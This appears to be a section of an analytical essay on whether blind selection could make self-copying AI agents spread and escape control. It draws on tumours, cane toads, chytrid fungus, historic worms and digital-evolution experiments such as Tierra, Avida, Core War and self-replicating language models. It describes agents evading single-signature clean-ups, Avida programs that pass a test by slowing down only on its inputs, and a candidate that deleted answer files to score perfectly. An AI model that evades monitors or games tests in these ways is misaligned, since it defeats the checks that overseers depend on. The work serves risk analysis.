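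The fitness and correction rate in the Price equation example are also invented, but researchers could estimate both for real models. Laufer and colleagues' family trees show which models on Hugging Face descend from which others. Researchers could test comparable models for a trait such as flattering users, then count each model's descendants and how many of them still flatter. The number of descendants would help estimate the selection term, and the number that still flatter would help estimate the transmission term. However, models that flatter might also differ in other ways that affect how often developers build on them.

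The race models have the least data behind them. Han and colleagues used theory partly because data on the AI race were hard to obtain, and Fernández Domingos and Han chose the speeds and risks in their experiment. A company could help estimate s by working out how many weeks a safety test adds to a release. Estimating r is much harder because it requires knowing how often skipping the test leads to a serious setback, and the worst setbacks may be too rare for a reliable estimate.

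## Cancers, invasive species and computer worms as precedents

Nobody has good data on how long an unauthorised AI agent would last before someone removed it. Tumours, invasive species and computer worms are better documented. They all multiply without foresight, often while a body's defences or engineers work to get rid of them. They therefore offer a way to test Carlsmith's doubt that harm could get very far without something that seeks power.

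### Cancer

A dividing cell makes occasional errors in copying its DNA, and its daughter cells inherit them. A few of these errors make a cell divide more often or survive when it should die, so the cells of a single body meet Lewontin's conditions. *Cancer across the tree of life*, a review of cancer-like growths in multicellular organisms, describes cancer as a breakdown of the cooperation that bodies depend on. Biologists say that cancer cells "cheat", but like "selfish", the word doesn't imply a motive here.

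*Principles of cooperation across systems* lists five kinds of cooperation that cancer cells abandon. Healthy cells limit their own division, die when the body needs them to, do their own jobs, take only their share of resources and maintain the tissue around them. Several controls enforce this cooperation. Most human cells can divide only about 50 times, because the protective caps on their chromosomes get shorter with each division. Badly damaged cells usually destroy themselves, and the immune system kills many abnormal cells that don't. A dangerous tumour has to get past all these controls, which generally takes several mutations in one line of cells and often decades.

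Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, discuss two further controls. Many animals start life as a single cell, so their cells are genetically almost identical and have little to gain by competing. Many also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm, so a cheating skin cell cannot pass its mutation to the next generation. A firm that restarts every AI agent from one approved file imposes something like the first control, because the restart erases whatever an agent picked up in use. An agent that carries its notes from job to job is not subject to this control. But Howe and colleagues point out that many multicellular organisms thrive without either control, so neither is essential.

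Complex multicellular life has evolved independently at least seven times, so ways to keep selfish cells in check have evolved repeatedly. That is encouraging, but these controls came from hundreds of millions of years of selection, in which bodies with poor controls died young and left few descendants. No comparable process has selected among human societies for their ability to control AI.

In *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, Bertolaso and Dieli (2017) argue that the gene-centred version of this account of cancer, which is common in cancer research, has empirical problems. If they are right, selection among mutant cells explains less about how tumours begin. The case for selection is stronger in tumours under treatment, where evidence on drug resistance supports it.

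Tumours also show that selection favours traits that increase reproduction now, whatever their later effects. A cell that divides faster leaves more descendants this month, even if the growing tumour will kill the body and every cancer cell with it next year. A trait could likewise spread among AI agents even while it was ruining the company that ran them.

A few cancers have outlived their hosts by becoming infectious. One spreads between dogs, mainly when they mate, and all its cells descend from a tumour in a dog that lived thousands of years ago. Vets can usually cure it. Another spreads among Tasmanian devils when they bite each other's faces. Biologists first saw it in 1996, and it has since cut some devil populations by more than 80%, although the species survives. Biologists know of only a handful of infectious cancers, probably because a tumour cell needs a route into another animal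 and some way to avoid that animal's immune system. To spread beyond one company's computers, an AI agent adapted to them would similarly need a route into other computers and some way to avoid their defences.

Cancer cells that exploit the body may still help each other. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that selection among clusters of cells could favour those that produce growth factors or attract blood vessels. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* adds that cheats could in theory also arise within such a cluster and break it up. Cooperation among cancer cells fits Hendrycks's expectation that AI systems could be generous to each other and harmful to people, but the possibility of cheats suggests that their alliances might not last.

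### Why partial control can produce resistance

Doctors often give a cancer drug at the highest dose a patient can tolerate until the tumour starts growing again. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, a thousand of which happen to resist the drug. If the drug kills all the others, the thousand survivors need only 20 doublings to make a billion, and the same drug will then do almost nothing. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* says that this way of dosing "maximally selects for resistance and rarely leads to cure".

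Abiraterone, a drug for advanced prostate cancer, is a well-studied example. It blocks an enzyme that cells need to make testosterone, on which most prostate tumours depend. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues report in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (2017) that with standard dosing, tumours evolve resistance and start growing again after a median of about 16.5 months. They modelled three competing types of cancer cell: one that needs testosterone from elsewhere, one that makes its own and one that needs none. In their simulations, standard dosing strongly favoured the last type.

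Their alternative, adaptive therapy, leaves some drug-sensitive cells alive to compete with the resistant ones. Doctors track the tumour through PSA, a protein that prostate cells release into the blood. They stop the drug when PSA falls below half its starting level and resume it when PSA returns to the starting level. *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* reports a pilot study in which the tumours of 17 patients treated this way took a median of 33.5 months to progress, against 14.3 months for 16 patients on standard dosing. Median survival was 58.5 months against 31.3, and the adaptive group went without the drug for 46% of the time.

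The differences are large, but the study was tiny and the patients in the comparison group had chosen standard dosing themselves. In *Response to Mistry*, a reply to a critic of their early results, the researchers say the groups had similar tumour grades and starting PSA levels, but acknowledge that this "still is not a randomized control". The pilot is better evidence that resistance evolves under heavy treatment than that adaptive therapy doubles survival.

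In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues conclude from cases like these that attempts to control evolvable AI will select for the ability to evade the controls, unless the controls are 100% effective. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* goes further in its account of their work, reporting that bacteria and pests have evolved ways round every human attempt to stop them.

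Partial control does not always backfire. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, although for most of the campaign it protected only part of the world's population. Resistance to vaccines is much rarer than resistance to drugs. In 2017 the biologists David Kennedy and Andrew Read proposed two reasons for this. Vaccines act before a germ has multiplied inside a patient, so selection has fewer mutants to act on. They also usually prompt the immune system to attack several parts of the germ at once, so a single mutation seldom helps. Partial control is therefore most likely to backfire when it comes late, uses one method and leaves a large, varied population of survivors.

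The same should hold for AI agents. If the copies rewrite their own prompts and a clean-up relies on one telltale phrase, the survivors will soon be the copies without that phrase. The counterpart of adaptive therapy would be to leave some easily detected agents running so that they use up resources that stealthier ones need. This could work only if the two kinds compete for them, and agents running on different stolen accounts mostly would not.

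### Invasive species

An invasive species is one that people have moved outside its natural range and that does harm there. IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the world's wildlife and ecosystems, counted more than 37,000 established alien species in its 2023 assessment and found evidence that over 3,500 of them, just under 10%, do harm. The share of all introductions that lead to harm is lower still, because many species die out before they become established. By an old rule of thumb, about one introduced species in ten establishes a population, although later research on mammals, birds and fish found rates closer to one in two.

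IPBES estimated that the minority of introduced species that become invasive cost the world over $423 billion in 2019, and that this cost had at least quadrupled every decade since 1970. Invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded plant and animal extinctions and were the only cause of 16%. People had often known about the problem for decades, so species that cannot plan can still do great damage even when people are aware of them.

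About 90% of the global extinctions that IPBES linked mainly to invasive species were on islands, where native animals had often evolved without similar predators or competitors. People have also had the most success removing invaders from islands. IPBES reports that 88% of about 1,550 eradication attempts on islands over the past century succeeded. People can reach every invader in a small area with a clear edge, which they could not do across a continent. The nearest equivalent to an island for AI agents is a single company's data centre.

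Most invasive species arrived already able to feed, hide and breed, because their ancestors had evolved in the wild. Boudry makes a similar point about the COVID virus. This counts against any close comparison with AI agents, which have evolved under human control. However, a species can also become better at spreading after it reaches a new area, as cane toads did.

People brought cane toads to Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. Ben Phillips and colleagues reported in 2006 that the toads were spreading across Australia about five times as fast as in the early decades, and that the first toads to reach a new area had longer legs than later arrivals. Later work found that the offspring of toads at the front of the spread travelled farther than other toads raised under the same conditions, which suggests they had inherited the tendency.

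Selection may not be the whole explanation. The toads at the front have travelled farthest, and they breed with each other because no slower toads are there yet. Their offspring inherit fast-moving traits from both parents, and the fastest of those offspring form the next front. This process, called spatial sorting, could speed up an invasion even if fast toads left no more offspring than slow ones. The same would apply to AI agents that spread from one network to the next with inherited differences in speed. An investigator who examined only the newest outbreak would find the fastest spreaders, even if they were rare elsewhere.

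The toads changed in about 70 years, which is no more than several dozen generations. Boudry expects drives for self-preservation to take thousands of generations or more to evolve. He may be right about a whole set of drives, but a population can evidently become noticeably better at spreading in far fewer generations.

### Whether parasites spare their hosts

A sound mechanism supports Boudry's claim that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A parasite that can live on only one species has fewer hosts to infect as that species becomes rare. Eventually each infection leads to fewer than one new infection on average, and the parasite usually dies out before the last host does.

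The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians and upsets the balance of water and salts in their bodies until their hearts stop. According to *Chytridiomycosis Outbreak in a Chilean Giant Frog (Calyptocephalella gayi) Captive Breeding Program*, researchers have linked the disease to declines in more than 500 species and the presumed extinction of at least 90.

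These figures are disputed. *Bioclimatic and anthropogenic variables shape the occurrence of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* repeats them but cites papers that disagree, and *Ecophysiological Suitability of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Mexico* describes the 90 losses as local extinctions of populations, a much weaker claim. Some individual cases are clearer. *Major Emerging Fungal Diseases of Reptiles and Amphibians* counts the golden toad and the Panamanian golden frog as extinct in the wild. *Endemic Infection of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus in a Frog Community Post-Decline* reports that at least 14 frog species in Queensland vanished or declined sharply between 1979 and 1995 in rainforest that people had not disturbed.

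Researchers have found the fungus in over 1,375 species, so even 90 extinctions would be only about 7% of its known hosts. In South Korea, Brazil and South Africa it appears to live alongside amphibians without mass die-offs, according to *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infection in amphibians predates first known epizootic in Costa Rica*. Boudry's claim that parasites "rarely" wipe out their hosts therefore still holds, though it is much less reassuring about any particular host.

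The fungus can destroy a species because it does not depend on that species to survive. When a vulnerable frog becomes rare, hardier amphibians go on carrying the infection. In *Riders of a Modern-Day Ark*, the ecologist Ross Alford says the fungus probably lives on things other than amphibians as well. *Hybridization Facilitates Adaptive Evolution in Two Major Fungal Pathogens* describes the most widespread lineage as unusually virulent, and the international trade in live amphibians carried it to animals that had never been exposed to it. Keepers can easily cure captive frogs, but nobody has a practical way to treat every frog in a rainforest.

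Whether a feral AI population would spare its hosts thus depends on what counts as the host. If it could live on many organisations' computers, selection would not stop it from ruining a particular hospital or bank, because the agents could persist elsewhere. If the host is society as a whole, a population that disabled the people who run power stations and replace broken chips would shrink along with them, as in Lo and Zhao's model, unless it could maintain itself. That decline would not necessarily save society, because a population can kill its host and die with it, as fatal tumours do.

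### Four computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone having to open a file or click a link. The first ones were harmless. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp, at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, wrote five that did jobs such as posting announcements. Four later worms have left good records of how fast they spread and what stopped them:

| Worm | Computers infected | Doubling time | How it ended |
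|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | Thousands | No reliable figure | Administrators removed it over several days |
| Code Red, version 2 (2001) | Over 359,000 in 14 hours | 37 minutes | Stopped at a preset time, then returned until people patched their computers |
| Slammer (2003) | At least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | Ran out of vulnerable computers within minutes |
| Conficker (2008) | 5 to 13 million after a year | No reliable figure | Its author lost control, but nearly a million computers were still infected after six years |

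Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a 99-line computer worm at six in the evening on 2 November 1988. Just over six and a half hours later, a Harvard programmer warned that a virus might be loose on the internet. Spafford reports in *The Internet Worm Incident* that the worm disrupted normal activity for many days. It had no instructions to damage anything. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, and the copies piled up until the machines could do little but run them. Morris had not intended this, but his simple mistake about how often the worm should copy itself caused the first major attack across a whole network.

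The Code Red worm shows how much a small change can matter. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software for which a patch was already available. The first version attacked a list of random addresses, but it started its random number generator from the same value every time. Every infected computer worked through the same list, so most attacks hit machines that were already infected or immune. A week later someone released a second version, which CAIDA, an internet research centre, found to be almost identical except that each copy generated its own list. This version infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Growing from one infected computer to 359,000 takes about 18 and a half doublings, or about eleven and a half hours at 37 minutes per doubling.

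In biology the change would look like a mutation with a huge effect on fitness, but a person made it, and the copies could not have. Defenders did not stop the first outbreak. Moore, Shannon and claffy found in *Code-Red* that most of the infected machines went quiet because the worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight. News reports warned that it would start again on 1 August, yet in the last week of July the share of patched machines grew by only about 1.5% a day. It rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm had returned. One estimate put the total cost of Code Red and its successor at $2.6 billion.

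Slammer spread too fast for anyone to respond. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) calculated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of copies initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one copy would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, they explain that it spread so quickly because it was small. The whole worm was 376 bytes, about as long as a short paragraph, and fitted into a single packet of data. Code Red had to wait for each target to reply before sending its four kilobytes, but Slammer could send copies as fast as the connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

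Within about three minutes, copies of the Slammer worm were sending 55 million packets a second and interfering with each other because they had used up the available bandwidth. Network administrators began filtering out the traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had reached over 90% of vulnerable machines in the first ten minutes. Slammer carried no code meant to do harm, but it interrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who studied the worm, told the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines.

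Conficker comes closest to an evolutionary arms race. It appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and its author released five variants by the following April. Infected computers looked for new instructions at 250 web addresses a day, generated by a formula. A coalition of companies and researchers worked out the formula and registered or blocked the addresses first. The author responded with a variant that could choose from 50,000 addresses a day and let infected computers update each other directly. Other changes disabled antivirus software and spread the worm on USB sticks. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US government, says the coalition largely kept the author from controlling the infected computers but failed to clean them up.

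The defenders' actions did lead to a more resistant version of the Conficker worm, as Müller and colleagues would predict. But a person watched the defenders and wrote new code in response, so Conficker is better evidence about planning than about blind selection. After that person lost control, no more variants appeared and the worm stopped adapting.

In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) tracked Conficker infections in 62 countries and found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the patch came out. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because the worm had run out of vulnerable computers, and then fell by 37% a year in the median country. National campaigns to help people clean their computers made no visible difference. Some internet providers may have ignored the infections because a worm that nobody controlled seemed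 harmless. The researchers thought ignoring them would be a mistake, because the same computers were open to other malware.

### Decades of malware without catastrophe

None of the four worms evolved in any meaningful sense. Some malware alters its own code as it spreads, but this is mostly disguise, and its behavior stays the same. Worms therefore show that a program can copy itself much faster than people can respond, even without planning or selection. They provide little evidence of how selection would improve a self-copying program over many generations.

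Boudry says that malware writers and defenders have fought each other for decades without truly catastrophic results, and that defenders have usually caught up long before every computer was infected. Even the NotPetya attack of 2017, often described as the costliest ever, did around $10 billion of damage, which was terrible for the companies involved but small relative to the world economy.

Computer worms are strong evidence against a simple version of the argument that selection leads to dominance. They copied themselves faster than anything in biology, and Conficker stayed on millions of machines for years, yet no worm gained control of anything that people could not take back. After Conficker's author lost control of it, the remaining copies received no further instructions and had no way to use a million computers to gain money or influence on their own.

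The mild outcomes were also partly luck, as Weaver's remark about hard drives suggests. The people who wrote Code Red and Slammer could have done more harm with little extra effort. Conficker's creator gained access to an enormous network, and its main known use was to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. If the mild outcomes depended on what a few people chose to do, they are weaker evidence that the defences were strong.

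More importantly, each worm relied on a small, fixed set of ways to break into computers. Slammer could exploit one flaw in one kind of database software, so it had no new targets once it had tried every machine with that flaw. Defenders could take their time studying a captured copy, because later copies would behave the same way. An AI agent that could find new flaws would not run out of targets so soon, because each copy could do the kind of work that Conficker's author did. But such an agent would be planning how to break in, even if it had no plan to gain power, so the history of malware remains a serious objection to the claim that systems could become dominant without any planning.

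### How AI agents differ from these cases

Copies of AI agents can be very small or very large. An open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, about 370 million times the size of Slammer. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits a second, which a good server had in 2003, would take about three hours. If the number of copies doubled every three hours, it would grow from one to 75,000 in about two days, which would give engineers time to notice. Connections inside data centres are now often at least a hundred times faster, so a shortage of suitable computers would probably slow the spread more than bandwidth would.

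The Slammer worm could run on any server with the right flaw. A model of 140 gigabytes needs one or more of the specialised chips that data centres use, depending on how much memory each chip has. These chips are expensive, so their owners are likely to notice if somebody else is using them. Smaller models run on ordinary laptops but can do less. Cancer cells and toads don't face a comparable limit, because they build their own machinery from food. As long as AI agents can't build their own hardware, the supply of chips limits how many can run at once, much as the number of vulnerable computers limited worms.

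If only the scaffold spreads, it could do so almost as fast as a worm. A 2,000-word set of instructions is about 12 kilobytes, three times the size of Code Red, and could pass between agents that already have access to a model through a company's service. But it would depend on that company, which could block the text or close the accounts for everyone at once. Doctors and ecologists have no similar control over cancers or invasive species. The company could not, however, stop agents running on open-weight models elsewhere.

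Computer worms changed only when a person rewrote them, while cancer cells and toads mutate constantly but at random, and most of their mutations are useless or harmful. AI agents that edit their own prompts and notes could combine frequent variation with deliberate improvement. Conficker's author took about five weeks on average to produce a new variant, and a coding agent could produce one in minutes. Most of the agent's variants would probably still fail, and an agent that spreads widely may not get useful information back about which edits worked. Even so, the way they vary is the biggest difference between AI agents and worms, and it makes the history of malware less reassuring than it first looks.

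Defenders can examine a captured agent, as they did with worms, and increasingly they can use AI to do it. But the response may still be slow. Patches were available for Code Red and Conficker, but owners of infected computers were slow to install them. The same people and companies would have to respond to a spreading AI agent, at least on machines that no large provider manages.

Carlsmith's contrast between things that seek power and things that merely do damage is therefore too sharp. Chytrid fungus and cane toads spread for decades without opposing anyone on purpose, and people failed to contain them because there was no way to reach them all. These cases are much weaker evidence that something people can't eradicate would also take control away from them. Tumours do destroy the larger system they belong to, but that system is a body, which cannot study the tumour or move its essential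 functions elsewhere. For an unplanned takeover, AIs would need traits that help them gain resources as well as make copies of themselves, and no computer worm has yet had such traits.

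## Experiments with evolving computer programs

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray called it fortunate that computer worms can copy themselves but cannot evolve. He had built Tierra, a system in which self-copying programs could evolve. Ray ran it on a virtual computer, a simulated machine whose programs are only data to the real one, partly for safety. Programs that evolved in the code of real computers might become viruses that kept changing and were hard to eradicate.

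Ray also doubted that ordinary machine code could evolve much, because almost any random change to it produces a useless program. So he gave Tierra its own language of 32 simple instructions, designed so that random changes would break programs less often.

### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra's memory usually held 60,000 instructions. Each run began with one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. It found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved that much memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Every program got a little processor time in turn. Once memory was 80% full, the system began removing programs, mostly old ones and ones that had made many errors. The system also flipped bits at random during copying, often enough to alter about one copy in every 12 to 31. The population therefore met Lewontin's conditions, and nobody gave the programs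 a goal beyond copying.

In Tierra, a single flipped bit could produce a parasite. Programs found parts of their own code by searching for markers, which are short patterns of instructions. In the original program, the marker at the end and the marker for the copying routine differed by one bit. If a mutation made them the same, the program's search for its end stopped early, at the copying routine. It then calculated its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and produced a shortened copy without the copying routine.

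That shortened program could not reproduce alone. But Tierra stopped programs from overwriting each other's code while letting them read and run it, so the short program could find a copying routine in a neighbour a few hundred instructions away and use it to copy itself. This parasite did not damage its neighbour directly, but it had less code to copy and so competed strongly for space. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took well under an hour on Ray's laptop.

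Parasites did not wipe out their hosts. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a copying routine to use one. Their failed searches counted as errors, so the system removed these parasites and the hosts recovered. Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites and dominated for long periods, although 51-instruction parasites sometimes got past this resistance.

Other programs, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control instead of handing it back. It also replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's, so from then on the parasite's processor time went into copying the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Programs that could reproduce only in groups appeared next, followed by cheats that exploited the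 groups.

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (1995), Ray reports that a run of Tierra, his system for evolving computer programs, produced programs of 366 different lengths over 526 million instructions. A run of 2.56 billion instructions produced 1,180 lengths. Fewer than a third of these lengths ever had five or more programs at once. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, Lehman, Clune and colleagues write that Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

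Tierra is very good evidence that exploitation can evolve without a planner. No program in it had a model of its surroundings, and the first parasite arose from a miscalculated length. Müller and colleagues make the stronger claim that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios "reliably" leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation. Tierra supports this for cheating and parasitism, but its parasites depended on Ray's decision to let programs run each other's code. If he had blocked that, the 45-instruction program would have died without offspring.

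### Programs that slowed down for a test

Avida is a later system in which small programs copy themselves and earn extra processor time by doing calculations. Lehman and colleagues recount that the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to study how such programs evolve to withstand frequent mutations, so he had to stop them from evolving to copy faster instead. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

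The copying rate stayed level at first but then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had been giving every mutant the same test inputs. Some mutants copied quickly in normal conditions but stopped copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test.

Ofria changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. Some programs now sometimes skipped the calculations that sped up their copying. A program that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, it could go on to copy faster than its ancestors. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors in the normal environment.

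The programs had no representation of Ofria, the test or what would happen if they failed. Their behavior looks like deception because a person who behaved this way would be hiding an ability from an examiner. Suppose one fast mutant in 10,000 happens to stop when it receives the test inputs. The test deletes the other 9,999, and the descendants of the one that stopped spread. The test removed the fast programs that failed, so no program had to work out how to pass.

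The case bears on the argument between Boudry and Müller's group about judging AI systems by their behaviour. Boudry and Friederich argued that selfishness could grow under human breeding only if developers repeatedly failed to notice it. Something similar happened for a while in Ofria's experiment, even though he was measuring the trait he wanted to prevent. He noticed because he could also see how fast programs were copying themselves across the whole population. His last method worked because it measured programs in the environment where they normally ran. A company that only tests AI agents before release would have no measurements of how they behave in use.

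Lehman and colleagues describe similar results in systems where people set the goal. One experiment evolved repairs for faulty software and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to every candidate. In another experiment, robots had evolved to treat a blue light as a sign of food, and some competing robots evolved to shine blue beside poison. These cases show that selection can produce cheating and false signals under human control too, but not how often, since Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and looked for surprising ones.

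### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida start with a self-copying program that a person wrote, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one in *Computational Life*. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In each round, the system paired strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a program and then separated the two halves. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, but these let a program rewrite itself and its partner. There was no explicit fitness function to score the strings or select which to keep.

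In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 rounds. A simple self-copying program copied its own code over its partner, whatever the partner contained. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation, and they concluded that self-copying programs arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, revises that conclusion using a method that detects individual self-copying programs before they take over. When programs interacted, the first self-copying one appeared after about five million programs on average. Generating strings purely at random took 29 million, but only 450,000 when about half the bytes were instructions. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find self-copying programs, though they need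 it to spread.

For AI agents, what happens after the first self-copying program appears matters more than how it arises, because a person could write one or tell an agent to copy itself. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one working self-copying program into a random soup, a takeover occurred within 128 rounds only 22% of the time. A lone copy may meet a partner that overwrites it before it reproduces. A new kind of AI agent could likewise disappear by chance even if its reproduction number was above one, so a few failed outbreaks would not prove that the next one would fail.

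The results also depended on the programming language. In a simulation of a real processor, the Z80, one kind of self-copying program often took over and was then replaced by another with a better copying method. In a language with only one instruction, no self-copying program appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand in that language was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by chance. When they added a self-copying program, it often took over quickly.

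### Core War with a language model

The changes in these systems were mostly blind. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to make the changes. They worked with Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a simulated memory of 8,000 cells and try to make each other crash. The researchers gave the model a warrior's code and asked for changes that might improve the warrior. A simulator scored the new warrior by how long it survived and how few others survived alongside it.

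In each round, the researchers evolved a new warrior to beat the winners of all earlier rounds. They ran this process 96 times for 20 rounds each, starting from different human-written warriors. They then tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors. Winners from later rounds could beat or tie a larger share of them, and one evolved warrior beat 80%. Warriors evolved against a single fixed opponent could each beat or tie only about 28% of the human-written warriors on average. Facing a changing set of opponents seems to have favoured methods that work against many kinds of rival.

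Warriors from different runs also came to behave more alike, although their code did not. The effect was weak and appeared only when the researchers compared many runs. If something similar happened among AI agents that evade filters, defenders would have a better chance of catching them by looking for the behaviour than by searching for a particular piece of text, because agents with different text could behave the same way.

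This is breeding, because people chose the scoring rule and the software kept the winners. The language model used its knowledge of programming to suggest changes, while the warriors had no plans. Planning can therefore help create variation even if the programs that spread do not plan. Anyone who claims that no planning is involved when AI agents rewrite their own prompts would have to specify whether they mean planning in how changes are made or planning by the agents that spread.

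### From tiny programs to AI agents

Tierra's original program takes up 50 bytes. The 140-gigabyte open-weight model in the earlier comparison with worms is nearly three billion times as large. Ray's laptop could run enough instructions to copy the program about four times a second, whereas sending that model to another computer could take hours. Whole models would therefore go through far fewer generations in the same time. Prompts and notes are much closer in size to Tierra's programs.

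Mutations would also affect AI agents differently. One flipped bit could remove a Tierran program's copying routine and make it a parasite. A large neural network spreads most of its abilities over many weights, so a single small random change would probably not have so large an effect. Prompts are easier to change usefully, especially if a language model does the rewriting. On its own, GPT-4.1 mini wrote warriors that beat only 1.7% of human-written ones on average, but repeated rewriting and selection produced much better warriors.

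Tierra, the random soups and Core War had no defenders trying to stop harmful programs. Tierra removed programs for being old or making errors, not for exploiting others, and Ray watched the parasites without intervening. In the Avida case, one person tried to hold back a trait and succeeded after two failed attempts. He worked alone, but unlike defenders on the internet, he controlled the whole system and could measure every program in it. The programs also could not understand what he was doing.

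Complexity seems to level off in many of these experiments. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Tierra's results as "limited but interesting", and in one of their own systems very short self-copying programs changed little after they appeared. Selection often favoured simplicity. When every program in Tierra got the same processor time, shorter programs could reproduce faster, and the cheats that exploited groups had only 27 instructions. In Core War, change slowed over the rounds, though partly because each new opponent made up a smaller share of a growing field.

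Selection can even stop further adaptation. Lehman and colleagues mention an experiment in which digital organisms could evolve their own mutation rate. Most mutations are harmful, so selection turned mutation off, which helped the organisms in the short run but kept them from adapting later.

This is some evidence against expecting blind selection to turn simple programs into capable ones. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, which start with abilities they gained in training and work in a much richer environment than 60,000 instructions of memory. Tierra's fixed memory also limits what we can learn about dominance from its parasites. They could take space from other programs, but no program could obtain more memory than Ray had provided, so Tierra could not test whether unplanned traits would help a population gain resources from outside.

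## Experiments that put language-model agents under selection

Unlike Tierra's programs, language-model agents have learned from a vast amount of human writing. This makes experiments with them more relevant to the argument but harder to interpret, because selection, learning and imitation can all produce the same behavior. Suppose a company's sales agent exaggerates more every month. This would be selection if the company runs many versions and keeps the ones that sell most. It would be learning if a single agent noted that exaggeration worked last time. It would be imitation if the company told the agent to win a sales contest and it wrote what salespeople in its training text tend to write.

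In the Price equation, keeping and dropping versions counts as selection, while an agent's changes to its own notes count as transmission. To separate the two, researchers can repeat an experiment with randomly chosen survivors, as in the bacterial experiment Rainey reported. If exaggeration rises as fast with random survivors as it did in the original experiment, selection isn't the cause.

Much of the research on "self-evolving" agents does not involve selection between agents. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, use the term for any agent whose changes follow a feedback signal, persist across sessions and do not need approval at each step. An agent that never competes or reproduces can meet all three conditions.

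### Language models that copy themselves

The experiments in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) come closest to isolating selection. Most used tiny language models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. When prompted with "Let there be life!", a model wrote a string of Python code. The surrounding software ran the code, which built a new model and trained it to write the same string. Models sometimes made mistakes in the string, and their offspring inherited any mistakes that didn't break the code.

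One population had 100 models. In each generation every model received the same computing budget, paid for its own training and spent the rest on offspring. The number of offspring was:

k = ⌊(B − C)/R⌋

B is the budget, C is the amount of it used to train the model, R is the amount used for each offspring, and the brackets mean rounding down. The budget was 40 units and each offspring used one. Training the first model used 15.6 units, so it had 24 offspring, but only two were exact copies. The next generation was a random sample of all the models' offspring.

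Two copying errors then spread through the population. One made the model slightly larger, and its carrier produced 12 exact copies among 21 offspring. The other made the model learn faster, which raised the number of exact copies to 21 out of 25. Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose from about 5.5% to 92%.

These models were trained only on their own code, so they had no human stories about survival to imitate. The string was also the only way they passed on anything they had learned. Selection is therefore by far the best explanation for the improvement, though only better copying evolved.

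In a second experiment, Hintze added to the string a table of 64 letters that steered a simulated agent, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. At each step the software favoured the offspring with the best scores, and after 107 steps the score had risen from 47.5% to 100%. A simpler program that mutated the table without a language model improved about as fast, so the language model had provided copies and variation but no special advantage in solving the task.

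Traits that did not affect success decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, while the software selected only for accurate and efficient copying. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines containing the facts had changed, and the model answered only 84 of the 100 questions correctly. A safety rule in an agent's notes could decay in the same way, even without selection against it, if each generation rewrote the notes and nobody checked the rule.

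Selecting for the wrong thing could also destroy a population. In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how few resources their training used. A mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 places in generation 17, but its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

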